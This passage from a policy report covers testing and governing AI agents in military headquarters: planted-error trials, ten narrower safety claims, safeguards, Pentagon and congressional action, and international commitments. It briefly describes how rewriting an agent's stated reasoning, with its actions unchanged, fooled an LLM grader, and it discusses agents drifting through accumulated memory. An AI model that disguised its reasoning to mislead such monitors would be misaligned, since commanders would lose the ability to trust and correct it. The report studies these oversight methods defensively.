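| Staff B | 25 | 2.5% | 2 | 4% | 23 |
| Staff C | 200 | 20% | 20 | 40% | 180 |

Staffs A and B have the same override rate, but A catches ten times as many errors. Staff C rejects eight times as much advice as A but catches no more errors. A staff that catches 20 of 50 errors has a detection rate of 40 per cent, whatever its override rate. The last column also matters, because a staff could catch all 50 errors by rejecting all the advice it receives.

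Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate of a staff's detection rate. If the staff catches 20, its true rate could plausibly be from about 28 to 54 per cent. The measured rate is also likely to be higher than the staff's usual rate, because planting errors makes them more common. In a 2005 laboratory experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7 per cent of them when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. The organisers should therefore spread the errors thinly over the five weeks.

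Airports already run a similar test during daily work. Software projects an image of a gun into the X-ray picture of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. A headquarters could do the same with summaries and fuel estimates, but planting a false target in a live system would be reckless unless the software was certain to remove it before anyone could act on it. For targeting, it would be safer to test the staff in exercises and, as Richard and colleagues suggest, to record every rejection with the officer's reason.

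### Ten narrower claims

A staff trial tests people and software together, but the software also needs its own tests. Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence can't support a broad claim that an agent is safe for command and control. They propose ten narrower claims that testers might be able to defend, which this report applies to the division's planning agents.

| Claim | What it would mean in the division |
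|---|---|
| Bounded mission | The staff trusts the agent for planning river crossings from listed databases, and for nothing else |
| Correct steps | Testers can recognise a plan built on an out-of-date bridge table even when the plan looks good |
| Enforceable limits | Software blocks any order moving the reserve until an officer approves it |
| Detecting change | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation |
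| Finding the cause | They can trace the change, perhaps to a note in the agent's memory, and judge whether it was justified |
| Correction | When an officer withdraws a false report, every plan built on it changes in time |
| Composition | Testers have measured how the agents behave together as well as singly |
| Interfaces | They can read and test the messages that agents send one another |
| Tracing errors | They can follow a wrong fuel figure back to the agent that introduced it |
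| Emergence | They notice when the group does something that no single agent does |

The idea of a bounded mission comes partly from self-driving cars, whose makers specify the roads, weather and speeds a car can handle and then test it within those limits. Keeping an agent within such limits is harder in war, because an enemy will try to push it outside them.

Enforceable limits look more practical. A checking program compares the agent's output with a rule before the output becomes an action. It can enforce "no change to the reserve without approval", but "respect the commander's intent" is too vague for software to check.

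Testers could keep a frozen copy of the agent as they approved it, then give it and the current version the same sample of the day's tasks. If the answers diverge, the agent's accumulated memory may have altered its behaviour. To trace how errors spread, testers could insert a wrong figure into one agent's message and see which other agents repeat it. Richard and colleagues borrow this method from engineers who deliberately break parts of a system to see whether the rest detects the fault.

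Checking every step an agent takes is slow, so developers often use another language model to grade the record. That grader needs testing too. In one study, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the grader's false positives rose by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues would use such graders to find cases worth a closer look, but not to certify a system.

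Many of these methods come from recent papers and have not been validated in a headquarters, and nobody has established how large a change in behaviour should require a retest. The ten claims also don't cover whether a human can supervise the agent, which Richard and colleagues call the largest gap. The staff trial would supply some of the missing evidence. Where evidence is missing, they recommend that a named person own the remaining risk and that the approval to use the system expire under stated conditions.

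### Safeguards and what they cost

**Forming a human view first** protects a staff from building on the machine's first plan, which the War College team did. But if a planner spends five minutes writing down her own answer before opening each of 60 recommendations, that takes five hours, most of the time the software was meant to save. The rule makes sense for a few large choices, such as where to cross, but wastes time on road timetables. A planner may also become attached to her own answer and ignore better advice.

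If every sentence in an AI summary links to its dated source report, an officer can notice that the summary dropped a "probably" or that three reports rely on the same drone image. These links cost money to build and help only if officers open them, so a headquarters should count how often they do. AI explanations carry a subtler risk, because a fluent one can increase trust in bad advice.

**Independent checks** protect against common-mode failure only if the checker uses different evidence. Suppose a small team picks 20 target files at random each day and rebuilds each from the raw images and reports. If 5 per cent of all files are wrong, the team will find about one wrong file a day. At two hours a file, this takes five officers on eight-hour shifts. The team will miss most of the errors in a list of 1,000, but the commander can use its results to estimate how many there are.

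**Limits on volume.** A cap on the number of proposals protects the time reviewers have to judge each one. The twenty reviewers in the earlier example could give 24 minutes to each of 600 proposals, so the headquarters would send them no more than 600 in a shift. The cap may cause severe harm, since one of the proposals left over could concern a launcher that fires on the division that night. A commander should be able to lift the cap, but only through a decision recorded under her name.

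Practice without AI preserves the skills a staff needs to work during an outage and to check the software. If a section produces three times as much with AI as without it, working without AI one day in ten cuts its output over those ten days from 30 units to 28, or about 7 per cent. The newest officers should do most of the work on the day without AI, because experienced officers already know how to work without it.

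An armed force can name an owner for each setting, data source and type of product, so that staff know whom to ask, for example, why the weapons list is ranked by speed. CSET recommends that units appoint a Responsible AI Officer, modelled on existing safety officers, who would spread knowledge about the tools, record flaws and user mistakes, and report incidents to higher authority. The role takes up an officer's time, and its holder could become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures without having the power to switch anything off.

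An armed force can set its approvals of AI agents to expire, because an agent can change while its version number stays the same, making the original approval less meaningful over time. Richard and colleagues point to aviation and nuclear power as models for reopening an approval when behaviour changes, and to medical devices, whose makers can get advance permission for a limited range of modifications. Expiring approvals require repeated testing and may leave a staff without a tool in the middle of a campaign, so the staff needs a fallback before the approval runs out.

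CSET would apply the same principle to people. It wants operators to train on a system's limits, with formal examinations for those involved in lethal operations, and units to renew their certification regularly. It also wants commanders to decide when, where and in what context staff may use a tool, and to prepare them to change its settings as the risk changes. These rules are sensible for an army with enough instructors, but the department had trained so few of GenAI.mil's users by May that certifying everyone would take years. It would be better to certify the targeting cells first.

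If a headquarters could adopt only two of these safeguards, random independent checks and regular days without AI would probably be the best choice, because both also produce measurements. Officers may ignore a rule that they must form their own view first, and the commander wouldn't know.

### What the Pentagon has changed

American policy has mostly moved towards faster adoption. The AI strategy of January 2026 set the goal of adopting frontier models within 30 days of release but left the method to later guidance. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which, according to Kane and Chaudhry, can waive requirements on testing, contracting and hiring unless a law imposes them. The department missed its July deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and hadn't said anything publicly about their status by mid-August.

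Under this policy, a new model could be in use before a six-week trial of it had ended. The trial would still be useful, because much of what it measures, such as whether anyone still reads the patrol reports, depends on the staff's procedures and would probably stay the same under the next model. When a new version arrives, testers could repeat a small set of planted errors in a few days and run the full trial only when the staff changes how it works.

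President Trump reinforced the policy on 5 June with National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". One of the memorandum's four pillars was assurance, which means that AI should be reliable, controllable and compliant with the law. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that the memorandum assigned no office or money to this work.

The department has cut two offices that might have helped. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth roughly halved the staff of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the office that reports independently on whether weapons work in realistic conditions, leaving it with 46 people. He said the cuts would remove duplicated work. The department also cut its civilian-harm programme before the Minab strike, as described earlier. Congress had required a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence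 in 2022, and the plan was to place prevention specialists inside targeting teams. Salon's *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (2026) reports that the department's inspector general found these efforts largely "inactive". Such specialists can provide the independent check a target list needs, provided they look at evidence other than the list's own database.

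### Congress

In March more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth about the school strike, asking whether, and at what point, people reviewed AI's output, according to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026). In July ten Democrats, led by Senator Elizabeth Warren, sent him 20 questions about civilian protection and suggested that the cuts might have broken federal law. In September Democratic lawmakers complained to defence officials that the department had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations, according to Briseño's *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (2026).

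Oliverio reported that the hearing at which witnesses doubted that human approval is enough took place on 16 September. The host was a House body that examines human rights, according to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). It can publicise a problem, but it doesn't write legislation.

Any new law will most likely come through the annual defence bill. The House passed its version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the bill would create a programme to identify, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The committee's June version paired this programme with a framework for deploying AI models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

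Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to a defense bill that is meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced a separate bill, the Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, which would also limit AI-powered domestic surveillance (Güldoğan, *US senator introduces legislation to establish AI safeguards for Pentagon operations*, 2026).

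None of this was close to becoming law by late autumn. The Senate failed to open debate on its defence bill in July, and in mid-November the two chambers still had to agree on a text and pass it, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and have promised close oversight of the Pentagon from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes a push that month to use the bill to tighten controls on chip exports, but those controls have little to do with headquarters.

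The Senate proposals concentrate on who authorises lethal force, which is important but wouldn't address most of the effects described here. Central Command says humans made the final decisions in Iran, so a rule requiring this would have changed little about the procedure before the Minab strike. The House's incident programme would help more, since it could show that several headquarters had made the same mistake, but it would record only what people noticed. The captain who no longer looks for silent outposts has no incident to report, so planted errors are still necessary.

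### The case for speed and the case for evaluation

The department's main argument is that enemies won't wait. Admiral Cooper said during the Iran campaign that AI helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, told senators in May that the United States led China in AI by six to twelve months. If he is right, a six-month evaluation could use up the whole lead. Michael also said that the department's directive on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran, and he expects such rules to change more often than before.

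Delaying a new model for testing can also do harm. If the new model makes half as many errors in its summaries, the staff keeps using the worse one for as long as testing lasts. Some of the old rules also needed to be removed. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the present policy, call the removal of those barriers long overdue.

Kane and Chaudhry argue that evaluation helps adoption. Generative models do many tasks and change constantly, so an office can't rely on a single test. If nobody has worked out where a model fails, officers will discover its failures during operations, lose confidence in it and stop using it, even if the department deployed it in 30 days. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that military advantage depends more on how widely a force can absorb a technology than on who fields it first.

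A spring 2025 benchmark, cited as evidence of how unreliable the models can be, found that frontier models gave made-up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. It is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and answering short questions is quite different from summarising reports that an officer has supplied. The wide range is still a good reason to test a model on the particular task a staff wants it for.

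Competition with China is a stronger reason for some military uses of AI than for others. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* urges governments to ask whether a faster tempo is necessary in a given case or comes from what the scholar Zena Assaad calls a "fabricated fear of falling behind". An air-defence crew facing a missile clearly needs speed, but a planning cell with two days to write an order may not.

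Both sides could accept different deadlines for different work. A bad summary of a leave regulation wastes an afternoon, so the department could reasonably release a new model for that job in 30 days and correct it later. Because a bad target file can kill a roomful of children, the department could give a new targeting model to only one headquarters within the 30 days, with planted errors and a second team checking samples, and extend it to the others when the results are good. Richard and colleagues also favour fielding in stages, because some evidence appears only when a model is in use. The army would get its early experience, and nine divisions out of ten would be safe from a fault in the new model. Those nine would also have to wait for it, which a commander under attack might find unacceptable.

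### International commitments

States have made several promises about military AI, most of them non-binding. The most relevant is a political declaration that the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. These states promise to test military AI rigorously for well-defined uses throughout its life, and to train the people who use or approve it to understand its limits and resist automation bias. A 30-day goal fits that promise only if much of the testing continues after deployment. Under NATO's 2021 principles, members should be able to trace and govern their AI, and switch it off when it behaves in unintended ways.

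In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The next month the United Nations General Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage of its life cycle. Progress since then has been slow. Neither the United States nor China endorsed the declaration on responsible military AI at a summit in Spain in February 2026. Project Ploughshares wrote that spring that both countries appeared disengaged from many efforts to set limits, and it argues that middle powers such as Canada must help to shape norms and governance frameworks.

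States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions are legally bound to review whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be lawful. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers software that only recommends a target, but it almost certainly doesn't cover a program that writes fuel estimates. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

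Alliances have a practical reason to go further. In a scenario that Richard and colleagues describe, several allies connect their national AI systems to one coalition system. Each ally brings its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority. As soon as another ally connects, the list of connections that testers certified is out of date, and the systems may be exchanging information in ways that no national authority approved. A country that had promised to keep its AI under human control would therefore need to test again each time a partner joined, with that partner's help.
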